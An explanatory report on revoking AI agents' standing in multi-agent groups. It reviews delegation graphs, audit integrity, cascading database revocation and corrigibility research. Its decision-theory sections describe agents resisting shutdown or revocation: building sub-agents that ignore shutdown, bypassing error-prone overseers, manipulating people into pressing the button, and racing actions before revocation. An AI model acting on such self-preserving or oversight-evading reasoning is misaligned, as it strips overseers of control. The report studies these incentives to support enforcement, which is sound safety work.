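# Granting, Auditing and Revoking the Standing of AI Agents in a Group from Outside

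## What it means for an outside party to control an agent's standing

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. Besides replying to a user in text, as a chatbot does, it may send email, edit a database, buy goods or run code. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that "plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, distinguishes agents, which decide what to do as their model runs, from ordinary software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand.

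One model can power many agents at once. Chan and colleagues call each of these an agent instance, with its own user, memory, history and tools. Two instances of the same model may work for rival companies under different permissions, and excluding one need not affect the other.

Many jobs now go to groups of agents. Typically an orchestrator, or planner, splits the job and hands parts of it to other agents. Some are specialists, which take work from any planner with the right to call on them. Others are sub-agents, which a planner creates for one task and then discards. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that each agent may have its own identity and credentials, so what a group can do depends on which agents are in it as well as on what the planner decides. The agents can also have different owners, since current protocols let a planner in one company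 pass work to an agent in another.

In an example group of four agents, an overseer authorises two planners, A and B. Both delegate work to a specialist, C, and C delegates part of it to D, which another company runs. All four write to one shared project record. If something goes wrong with A's use of C, the overseer must cut A off from C while B's work carries on.

Each recorded act by which one party passes authority to one agent is a *delegation edge*. The example has five: overseer to A, overseer to B, A to C, B to C, and C to D. The overseer's authority is the *root*, a source of authority that no agent in the group has delegated. The example combines two situations that Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) study separately in *VERA*: a specialist with more than one delegator, and a delegation chain that crosses from one company's systems into another's. Neither is unusual among 25 test cases that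 they ran on LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent groups, where 13 had an agent with several delegators and 8 had agents shared across companies. These counts don't show how often businesses build groups this way.

### What switching off a process leaves behind

Stopping the program that runs A ends one process but not A's membership. By then A may have put a message in a queue, set a timer, given C a credential or registered a webhook (a request that another service call back when an event happens). *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls such things carriers, because they can carry authority after the process that created them has ended.

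In one example, a task leaves a message in a durable queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the token that started it, and sees the process exit. All three observations are accurate and suggest that the task has stopped, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

In a sense, the other members also carry A's standing. C may keep working on a job from A after A has stopped or changed its plan, and B may rely on a decision that A wrote into the project record last week.

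So the overseer has to control more than a process. *Standing* is what a group and its systems let an agent do as a member: act, write to shared records, vote or approve, and delegate. The *overseer* is the party outside the group that grants, audits and revokes standing, and may be a person, a company, a regulator or a body they appoint. Zhou and Zhang define authority as the resources an agent may access and the effects it may produce. Standing includes all of that and the weight other members give to an agent's approvals and records, which a system of passwords and permissions may never record.

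### Four acts that people confuse

Cancelling a task is an attempt to stop one piece of work. Zhu and Wang point out that the main agent protocols treat cancellation as a cooperative request. An endpoint that acknowledges the request has agreed only to try to stop, and it may be too late to stop the work. Even a successful cancellation does not change any agent's standing, so A could give C a new task a second later.

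Revoking a credential disables a key or token that an agent uses to prove what it may do. It does not stop requests that a service has already accepted, and it may not disable other credentials derived from it. Some tokens let their holder make a copy with narrower permissions for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation down a chain of such copies a largely unsolved problem, because there is no clear way to notify every holder.

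When an agent's membership in a group ends, the other members stop accepting its writes, approvals and delegations, though it may keep its identity and its place in other groups. They can only do this if they know the membership has ended. The same problem has long existed in law with human representatives, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, extends it to AI agents. Revocation ends an agent's actual authority at once, but at common law a company that has presented the agent as authorised remains bound to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the change.

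Deprovisioning removes an agent's identity, along with its registration, its entitlements and the trust that other systems place in it. South stresses that this differs from revocation, because an identity whose credentials no longer work may still have its registration and trust relationships, which someone could revive. A proper removal deletes the identity at the provider that issued it and signals the deletion to every connected organisation. Those organisations remove the agent from their access lists, and someone takes over or shuts down whatever the agent owned. Companies do much of this for departing employees with SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across systems, but its extension to agents is still experimental.

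In the example, the overseer needs to withdraw only the edge from A to C, then deal with whatever has already passed along it. None of the four actions quite does this. Cancelling A's current task leaves the edge in place. Revoking all of A's credentials also stops work nobody objected to. Ending C's membership also takes C away from B. Deprovisioning A makes sense if an attacker has taken it over, but is excessive if the only problem is what A asks of C.

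### Six requirements

No standards body has published a list of requirements for this kind of control. This report synthesizes the six requirements here from the literature of several fields, mainly access control, distributed systems, auditing and law.

The closest published work on this subject is the companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility, meaning that people can stop an agent at any point and the agent cannot tamper with the stopping mechanism. It leaves retirement and decommissioning to future work, including revoking credentials, terminating sub-agents and preserving audit evidence.

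Official standards are at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to revoke agents' keys and protect their logs from tampering. They left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project, which would exclude D if nobody had vetted its owner. The draft drew over 600 formal responses. That November, Galluzzo (2026) was still presenting next steps in a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

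The requirements conflict. Expelling all four agents and erasing the project record would certainly cut A off from C, but it would also destroy the work the group exists to do.

The requirement of *outside grant* is that standing must begin with the overseer. A and B may pass authority on, but every chain of delegation must lead back to a root. Otherwise members could admit one another. If C and D could each vouch for the other, both would keep their standing even after every edge from A and B was withdrawn. South describes a looser practice, in which servers that offer tools to agents let any program sign itself up and collect credentials. This makes joining easy, but the servers end up with many clients that nobody can trace to an accountable person or firm.

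*Trusted audit* means the overseer can find out which agent did what, and on whose authority, and can rely on the answer. A bad entry in the project record might come from A, from C on A's instructions, or from D. An overseer who cannot tell these cases apart may punish the wrong agent and leave the culprit in place.

Under *revocation without consent*, the overseer can withdraw standing even if the agent or its peers object. An agent may resist because most goals are easier to reach from inside the group, and C may keep serving A simply because its task is unfinished. A control that relies on asking the agent to stop will fail in the cases that matter most. The design in *Law at the Speed of AI* sends the revocation to a separate component, which refuses the agent's further governed acts whether or not the agent cooperates.

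A revocation has *exact scope* if it removes authority from every agent that should lose it and from no others. Liu and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Over-revocation takes authority from agents that should keep it, as when software cuts off C and everything beneath it because A's delegation has gone, although B still authorises C. Under-revocation leaves authority with agents that should lose it. If C had depended on A alone, D should lose its authority too, but a system that can track only its own company's agents would stop at C. Because B's delegation is intact, C and D should both stay, and A loses only the power to direct C. This assumes that one valid delegation is enough. The answer would be different in a group whose rules require A and B to agree, and larger groups need a computation over the whole graph of delegations.

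The overseer also needs evidence that the revocation has taken full effect, or *verified completion*. Without it, the overseer may wrongly conclude that the old authority is no longer in use. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found agent frameworks in which a cancelled or timed-out run could still produce effects. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: nothing can still act on the old authority, something can, or the evidence does not settle the matter. A timeout never counts as success. Shared specialists make the check harder. C keeps its standing through B, so any job that C took on from A must either end or receive fresh authority that does not depend on A. Otherwise, C would still be acting on A's authority. The check does not reverse anything done before the revocation, such as a payment.

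The last requirement is *intact shared state*, meaning the records, memory, files and agreed decisions on which several agents rely. After a revocation, the group should be able to keep using these without treating withdrawn material as valid. In an experiment in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), three agents (an executor, a reviewer and a planner) shared a memory store that contained a revoked policy. With ordinary retrieval, the executor took the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs, and the reviewer agreed with it in 341 of those 354. When every agent's search filtered records by status, the unsafe actions fell to zero. The filter only works on records that someone has already marked as revoked. Someone must still decide which of A's many entries to mark, and deleting them all could also remove B's work. Few tools help with this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting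 memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change.

### An auditor to trust, and records to trust

"Trusted audit" can mean that the auditor is trustworthy or that the records are trustworthy no matter who reads them, and a group can have either without the other.

Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, as an example of an unreliable auditor. It claimed to verify the sites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. There is evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because a lax certificate appeals most to site owners who could not earn a strict one. The overseer in the example has the same worry if D's owner picks and pays the firm that inspects D. Better record-keeping would not help if the auditor never opens the records.

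*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-level scale for the integrity of records. At the first level, anyone with access can alter an entry without trace. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, a cryptographic link ties each entry to its neighbours, so changing one breaks the chain. At the fourth, entries carry digital signatures, and an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. Only two of the existing approaches that the paper surveys offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

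Signatures can't show that a record is complete, though. If C's operator removes the entry in which A told C to call D and then signs the rest, every signature is valid but the record gives a false account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires completeness as well as integrity. It also requires the parties to fix the policy at issue, the scope, the decision rule, the records, and who writes them before the check begins. It matters who writes the records because, as South observes, many systems log an agent's action on a user's behalf exactly as if the user had performed it. If D writes to the project record with C's credentials, even an honest and diligent auditor will blame C.

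Good records reduce the need to trust any one auditor, since a second auditor can repeat the first one's check. This works best for questions an auditor can answer mechanically from the records, such as whether an approval came before a write. Whether A's instructions to C were reasonable is a matter of judgement, so the overseer still has to choose an auditor carefully for that question.

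## Why revocation cannot depend on the agent's consent

A good audit can show the overseer that A should no longer direct C, but it gives A no reason to accept the decision. A may resist without malice or fear of death, simply because its goal is easier to reach with C's help. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose given their beliefs and preferences, shows when this tendency appears and what would remove it. In this literature, an agent "wants" or "prefers" something if it reliably chooses it, whether or not it has feelings.

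### Conditions for an agent that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its legitimate overseers. They imagine an agent with a shutdown button and a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

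1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It creates sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In a group, the condition on sub-agents matters most. If agent A obeys a shutdown order but a helper it created keeps running, the overseer has stopped A but not its work. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this in its model by using one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for the actual shutdown of the agent and all its sub-agents.

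Rewarding an agent for shutting down can give it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent will accept a loss to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to get it pressed. In the second case, the agent might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

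A more careful approach is utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapted from a technique of Stuart Armstrong's. It adds a correction to the utility function so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then gains nothing by interfering with the button. But the correction also leads the agent to violate the condition on sub-agents. Suppose A can build a helper in two ways. Building one that obeys shutdown commands means losing 0.01 units of task value. One that ignores them would do 1,000 units of damage if someone pressed the button. An indifferent A builds the helper that ignores them, because the correction compensates A for anything it would lose after a press, and only the 0.01 units affect its choice. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in task value and however large the damage. Armstrong's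 own version avoids this failure, but it leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

The adapted version can also lead the agent to arrange for its own button to be pressed. Say the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. With an arm that presses the button on tails, the button would go unpressed only on heads, so the agent calculates a value of 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution that met all five conditions.

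### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the agent unsure what its overseer wants. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's payoff but doesn't know exactly what that payoff is.

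In the robot's place, A might be considering an action worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed overseer would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, because the overseer's choice carries information that A lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly best whenever the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

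If A is certain that the action is worth +10, it has no incentive to defer. Deferring to an overseer who never errs is also worth 10, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes deferring worth less than acting. If the overseer errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth 9.5.

Human error weakens A's incentive to defer even when A is unsure whether the action is good. Suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. At the original odds, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which falls below zero once *e* passes 43%. A would then switch itself off, which makes it useless but doesn't threaten human control. The same calculation with other odds shows that the threat arises when A thinks the action is probably good.

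| A's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate above which A stops deferring | What A does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts without asking |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% | Acts without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

An agent that is 98% confident will bypass any overseer who errs more than about one time in 25, and few human reviewers err less often than that. Bypassing the overseer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the agent less confident than its evidence warrants, because it would then do less useful work.

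Later work extended the model and found further weaknesses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers' mistakes in the agent's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey. The agent defers to a shutdown command because the command is evidence about which actions are good, but under the wrong model it may no longer be evidence of that. Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection, using the example of an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and be willing to learn, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

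In the game, the robot's only source of information is whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Working in a group gives A many other sources, since it can read the project record and consult C and D. Each source makes A more confident, and so less willing to wait for the overseer.

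### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game describes one kind of agent. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) covers a much wider class, including agents that don't maximise expected utility. In the paper's setup, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only how likely the press is.

Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), and that its preferences don't change with the other options on offer. The agent also prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects, and doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects it ranks equally. It neither likes nor dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake. Thornley proves that any such agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the button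 unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed.

An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but Thornley shows that such neutrality is hard to get. Suppose an agent discovers facts in either a short run or a long run, and each run could yield from zero to five facts, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent's preferences are complete, so that it ranks any two prospects as better, worse or exactly equal, then at most 6 of these pairs can be ties, because one extra fact on either side breaks a tie. In the other 30 or more, the agent cares which run it gets, and so cares whether the button is pressed.

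An agent may also give up something it values to control whether it is shut down. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

Designers can therefore be sure that an agent won't resist only if they make it violate at least one of the conditions without making it useless. Thornley finds no condition for which that is clearly possible, though none of this proves that a real agent will resist. Training the agent to dislike tampering is the natural candidate, but it may not be enough. An agent punished in training for blocking the button may learn to avoid only that trick, and one with a general dislike of tampering may still do it when enough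 is at stake. The tricks that Thornley lists include enlisting other agents to block the button and creating versions of itself that ignore it, and an agent in a group of agents would have ready opportunities for both.

Thornley writes about shutdown. Losing standing is milder, since A would keep running without C, but the reasoning about the button still applies. It requires only that A prefers one position of the switch to the other and can affect which one it gets.

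### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion people draw from it, that it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad replies that what an agent prefers in general can differ from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the thing it has found on the pavement, but drops it when told to. Thornley's model contains no such request. If it did, the agent would learn something from the request, because a human who urgently wants it to stop has probably seen a danger. An agent that gives some weight to human wishes would also distinguish between tampering with the button unprompted and tampering with it after an order to stop, which breaks the condition that the agent doesn't care about tampering. Thorstad argues that restoring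 the pessimistic conclusion would require showing that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. That is a much stronger claim than that they won't always do what people want, and Thorstad considers the experiments on current models too narrow to establish it.

This is a good reply to the claim about catastrophe, but it helps much less with everyday revocation. When the overseer cuts A off from C over a budget or a change of supplier, the order isn't evidence of a coming disaster, and A may be right that the project will suffer. The argument that a request is evidence also relies on A trusting the overseer's judgement, so the error rates in the table still matter. And the argument shows only that an agent might comply, not that it will. The overseer must be able to remove A without first settling which of them is right about the odds.

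Cullen and colleagues, whose work builds on Thornley's, train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they have no reason to prolong their own. Thorstad also objects that this training makes agents less effective. The example is a grid world where agents collect coins and can press a button to extend a run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent extends the run and collects more coins, while the trained agent chooses at random between the two lengths. The trained agent's loss, which Thorstad calls a safety tax, grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins.

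The method has a more basic gap when used to control standing, because an agent trained this way still has preferences between runs of the *same* length. If the overseer withdraws A's edge to C but leaves A running, A's run is no shorter, so the training does not stop A from resisting.

### Agents that create other agents

Another approach is to rank obedience above everything else the agent could gain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the target exactly: once the overseer has ordered a shutdown, blocking it should always be worse than some other option. (Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.)

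Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an agent of roughly this kind. The agent has five separate utilities instead of a single reward. In descending order of weight, they reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify bypassing the human, lying or causing irreversible effects. Nayebi proves that, for a single round, the best policy meets all the conditions in *Corrigibility* except the one on sub-agents, which doesn't arise in one round. The paper also extends the proof to agents that spawn others.

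Real agents learn their utilities imperfectly and plan imperfectly, so Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure. A failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off unasked, lies or does something irreversible. In one round, this probability is at most a constant times the total error, and the constant shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. Over *T* rounds the bound is

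P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)),

where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, C again depends on the gaps, and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one round later.

The problem is the sum in brackets, which grows quickly with the number of rounds because the theorem holds only for small γ. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total reward in a round. One of these margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while the largest total reward is more than four times that weight because it also includes three larger weights. The requirement can therefore be met only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below one ninth. So the theorem covers only agents for which a reward one round away is worth less than a ninth of the same reward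 now, and Thornley's argument about patience implies that such agents are of little use. With γ that low, each extra round multiplies the bound by more than nine. At γ = 0.05, the sum is 21 for two rounds, 421 for three and 168,421 for five. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% over five rounds, the product of ε and C would have to be less than about 0.00000006.

The guarantee for sub-agents applies only to agents that another agent spawns, which in Nayebi's model means creating them with all five utilities inherited unchanged. That could include a helper that A creates for one task, but not C, which existed before A hired it, or D, whose values come from another company.

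The overseer could not close this gap by inspection alone, either. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the corrigibility conditions. The proof takes an arbitrary program and constructs an agent that misbehaves only if that program eventually halts. A checker that worked for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. An overseer can feasibly check behaviour over a fixed number of steps, but the resulting certificate covers only those steps. Nayebi recommends statistical guarantees and layers of incentives, detection and response, and says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

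### Interruptions that change what agents learn

An agent can also learn to resist being stopped. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. If its overseer keeps stopping it in one part of a building, it may learn to avoid that part or the overseer.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 by proposing safe interruptibility. In their account, an interruption temporarily forces the agent to behave differently, and the agent should learn as if the interruptions had never happened. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that some learning methods achieve this if interruptions are limited in frequency. These are off-policy methods, which can work out the value of one way of behaving while the agent follows another. The result covers what an agent learns from being stopped, but not the separate problem of an agent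 that already understands the switch and plans around it.

The proofs also assume that what happens next depends only on the present state of the environment, which is false when the environment contains other learners. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that a group can lose safe interruptibility even if every member's algorithm is safely interruptible by itself, because the agents learn from one another's behaviour. Suppose the overseer pauses C whenever A gives it a risky job. C may learn nothing wrong from this, but B sees that C often fails to answer and may stop using it, which would damage B's work even though the overseer meant to restrain A.

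The paper therefore proposes a different standard, dynamic safe interruptibility. Interruptions must not stop the agents from exploring or change how any agent updates its estimates from a given experience. Agents that can observe one another's actions can meet this standard under fairly realistic conditions. Agents that see only their own actions need to detect interruptions so that they can discard what they observed during them. Language-model agents seldom retrain while they work, but a note in the project record that C is unreliable could mislead B in much the same way. It would help if the overseer marked each interruption as such in the record.

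### Training agents to accept removal, or enforcing it

An overseer can try to make agents willing to go, or can make removal work whatever they want.

An agent's willingness to be revoked is valuable because a cooperative A can list the messages it has queued, hand over unfinished jobs and warn C that its instructions have lapsed. But training agents to cooperate offers no protection against an agent that someone else trained, or one whose values an attacker has overwritten. The training may also fail in situations unlike those it covered, and the overseer can't easily tell in advance that it will. Even a well-intentioned A may leave a timer running because it has forgotten that it set it.

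Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes building agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped control, it would switch itself off, so the goal would act as a tripwire. The main worry, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this is less serious than it looks. Another drawback for controlling standing is that an agent that wants to be shut down has no particular wish to give up one delegation edge while it keeps running.

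Enforcement puts the decision outside the agent, typically with a fence that blocks any action relying on revoked authority. It works on both A and D, and needs no theory of what either of them wants. It fails wherever an agent can bypass the fence. Soares and colleagues argue that it is unwise to build a system that wants to resist but cannot, because a capable agent will search for gaps that its designers missed. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. The overseer is another gap, since a fence can't stop A from persuading the overseer not to revoke its authority. It also can't stop A from rushing through its most important actions when it sees a revocation coming.

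Their argument counts against relying on enforcement alone, and is a good reason to train agents well. It doesn't show that enforcement is dispensable, especially for agents that the overseer had no part in training. The two methods also fail in different circumstances, so a gap in enforcement may never matter if A is willing to comply, and sound enforcement may work even if A is unwilling.

### The moral objection

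Removing an agent against its will might wrong it if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. A control designed to ignore its objections would then look much harder to justify. In a 2024 report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start preparing for it. Thornley also notes that shutting down agents to replace them raises ethical questions.

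A strategic form of the objection doesn't depend on consciousness. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) argues that if people can switch off or alter an AI at will, an AI with its own goals has reason to strike first. People who foresee this have reason to do the same. The paper proposes giving such systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. On this view, a harsh removal procedure could provoke the resistance it is meant to overcome.

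Revocation cannot depend on the agent's consent partly because standing is permission to act within somebody else's group. A client may cancel a contractor's building pass without the contractor's agreement, and this wrongs nobody unless it is arbitrary or withholds something the contractor is owed. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose are compatible with this, since an agent could keep a claim to payment for finished work without having a veto over its removal.

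Another reply is to pause the agent and preserve it. The overseer can revoke A's standing at once and store its model weights, memory and working state, without any live credentials. Someone can then restore A if the removal was a mistake, and if A turns out to have interests, it will have lost time but not its existence. Storage is cheap, and the saved state is also useful evidence for an audit. Anthropic adopted part of this idea in November 2025, when it committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. However, restoring A would also require its memory and history. It is far from clear whether any interests would belong to the instance or to the model behind it.

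Preserving an agent instead of deleting it answers the moral objection better than the strategic one. An agent with a deadline on Friday loses almost as much from a month's pause as from deletion, so it has almost as much reason to resist. A fair hearing might do more, provided it comes after the removal. If A could delay its removal by appealing, every agent with something to hide would appeal. An overseer who suspends A before hearing its appeal keeps control of the group and can still correct a mistake, as long as nobody deletes A in the meantime.

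## Formal models of who loses authority when a grant is withdrawn

Enforcing a revocation at a fence requires knowing which agents to refuse. If the overseer withdraws the edge from A to C, the set of agents to refuse depends on who else has delegated to C and on what C has passed on. Database designers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they began letting users share access to tables and take it back.

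### Cascading revocation in databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) sets out the permission rules for System R, an IBM research database with no central administrator. The creator of a table could let other users read, insert or delete rows, and could let them pass these privileges on. Anyone who had granted a privilege could withdraw it. Under Griffiths and Wade's definition, a withdrawal must leave the permissions as if the grant had never happened.

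Revocation cascades because the withdrawn grant is treated as if it had never been made, and a user who never had a privilege could not have passed it on. But a user who also received the privilege from an independent source keeps it.

It is hard to tell whether a source is independent. Suppose A delegates to C, C delegates to D, and D delegates back to C. When A withdraws, a program that checks only whether C has another source will find D, and C and D will both keep their authority indefinitely. Griffiths and Wade prevented this by giving every grant a timestamp. When a user loses a grant, the program finds that user's earliest remaining grant of the same privilege and cancels every grant of that privilege the user made before it. It then repeats the procedure for each user who lost a grant. In this example, D's grant to C cannot support C's earlier grant to D, so the program cancels both.

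The timestamps also affect groups with no such loop. In the running example, suppose A delegated to C on Monday, C to D on Tuesday, and B to C on Wednesday. If the overseer withdraws Monday's delegation, C keeps its authority through B, but D loses its authority because C had only A's delegation to pass on when it delegated to D on Tuesday. C would have to delegate to D again to restore it. Cutting D off interrupts B's work needlessly if D is harmless, but it is safer if A had C bring in D for a bad purpose.

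Griffiths and Wade also let users choose the stricter result by labelling a grant. Revoking a labelled grant also revokes everything its recipient passed on under the same label, unless the recipient holds the same labelled grant from an independent source. An unlabelled grant of the same privilege does not prevent this.

### How far a revocation reaches

*Revocations: A Classification*, by Åsa Hagström and colleagues (2001), classifies the revocation rules of existing database systems. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, describes the result as three independent choices that together give eight schemes.

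*Propagation* decides whether agents further down the chain lose authority too. If an employee moves to another department, the permissions they gave to others can stay, but if they abused their position, those permissions should be revoked. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) had already added a revoke command that does not cascade.

*Dominance* determines what happens to grants from other people. A weak revocation leaves those grants in place, while a strong one overrides any made by people whose authority comes from the revoker. The overseer could use a strong revocation to remove C even if A and B both wanted to keep it. A could not override B's delegation, because B's authority doesn't come from A.

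*Resilience* concerns whether the revocation lasts. The revoker can delete the old grant or issue a negative authorisation, which is a standing ban that also blocks new grants. If the revoker only deletes the grant, A still has the right to delegate and could immediately authorise C again.

None of the eight schemes lets the overseer in the example stop A from delegating to C while leaving B's delegation alone. The bans in this classification apply to a recipient. A strong ban on C blocks B's delegation as well as A's, since both planners depend on the overseer. A weak ban affects only grants that the overseer made to C directly, and there are none. Cramer and Casini consider the weak ban a contradiction in terms, because a ban is supposed to block other people's grants and a weak revocation never affects them.

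They also found that some outcomes depend on which action happens to come first. Suppose the overseer has authorised both B and C directly, and is about to make a strong, cascading deletion of B's authority just as B is about to delegate to C. C keeps its authority if the deletion comes first but loses it if B delegates first, even though the overseer's own grant to C was valid.

In another of their examples, a deputy with the power to make strong revocations deletes B's authority and later turns out to be untrustworthy. Taking away the deputy's power does not restore B's authority, because the deletion left no record. Cramer and Casini therefore replace strong deletions with bans, which lapse when the issuer loses the right to ban. An overseer who lets agents remove other agents would want the same protection.

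Bans are also hard to define safely, as Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues show in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*. Under the 2001 definition, a system can admit a user even though every delegation chain behind that user includes someone who has banned them. A safer definition prevents this, but deciding whether a user has access then becomes NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Limiting the length of delegation chains makes the problem manageable, as does a strict hierarchy in which everyone has one superior.

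The difficulty comes from bans that delegates issue against one another. A group with an overseer can avoid it more simply by letting only the overseer issue bans. The software can then delete the banned agents or edges from the graph and trace what is left.

### VERA's rule for a withdrawn edge

VERA, the model by Liu and colleagues, represents agents as points in a graph and delegations as directed edges between them, which may not form a loop. The company that runs the delegating agent signs each edge, and the company that runs the receiving agent signs its acceptance. Revocation applies to an edge instead of a recipient's permission. An agent is active if at least one path of signed, unrevoked edges leads to it from a root.

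Write reach(*G*) for the set of agents that a root can reach in graph *G*. If the overseer withdraws edge *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*).

The software lists the agents that have authority before and after the withdrawal and compares the two lists. An agent loses authority exactly when every path to it from a root uses the withdrawn grant *e*.

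In the example, the overseer can still reach A, B, C and D after the edge from A to C is removed, because the path through B remains. The difference between the sets of agents reachable before and after the removal is empty, so no agent drops out of the group.

Many systems use cruder rules. A tree cascade removes the agent that received the withdrawn grant and everything below it. A single-company cascade does the same but stops at the company's boundary. The table compares them, assuming that one company runs A, B and C and another runs D.

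| Edge withdrawn | Agents that should lose authority | Tree cascade removes | Single-company cascade removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | None | C and D (two too many) | C (one too many) |
| Overseer to A | A | A, C and D (two too many) | A and C (one too many) |
| C to D | D | D (correct) | None (one too few) |
| A to C and B to C together | C and D | C and D (correct) | C (one too few) |

Over-revocation stops legitimate work, while under-revocation is a security failure. A single-company cascade can commit either error, depending on the edge.

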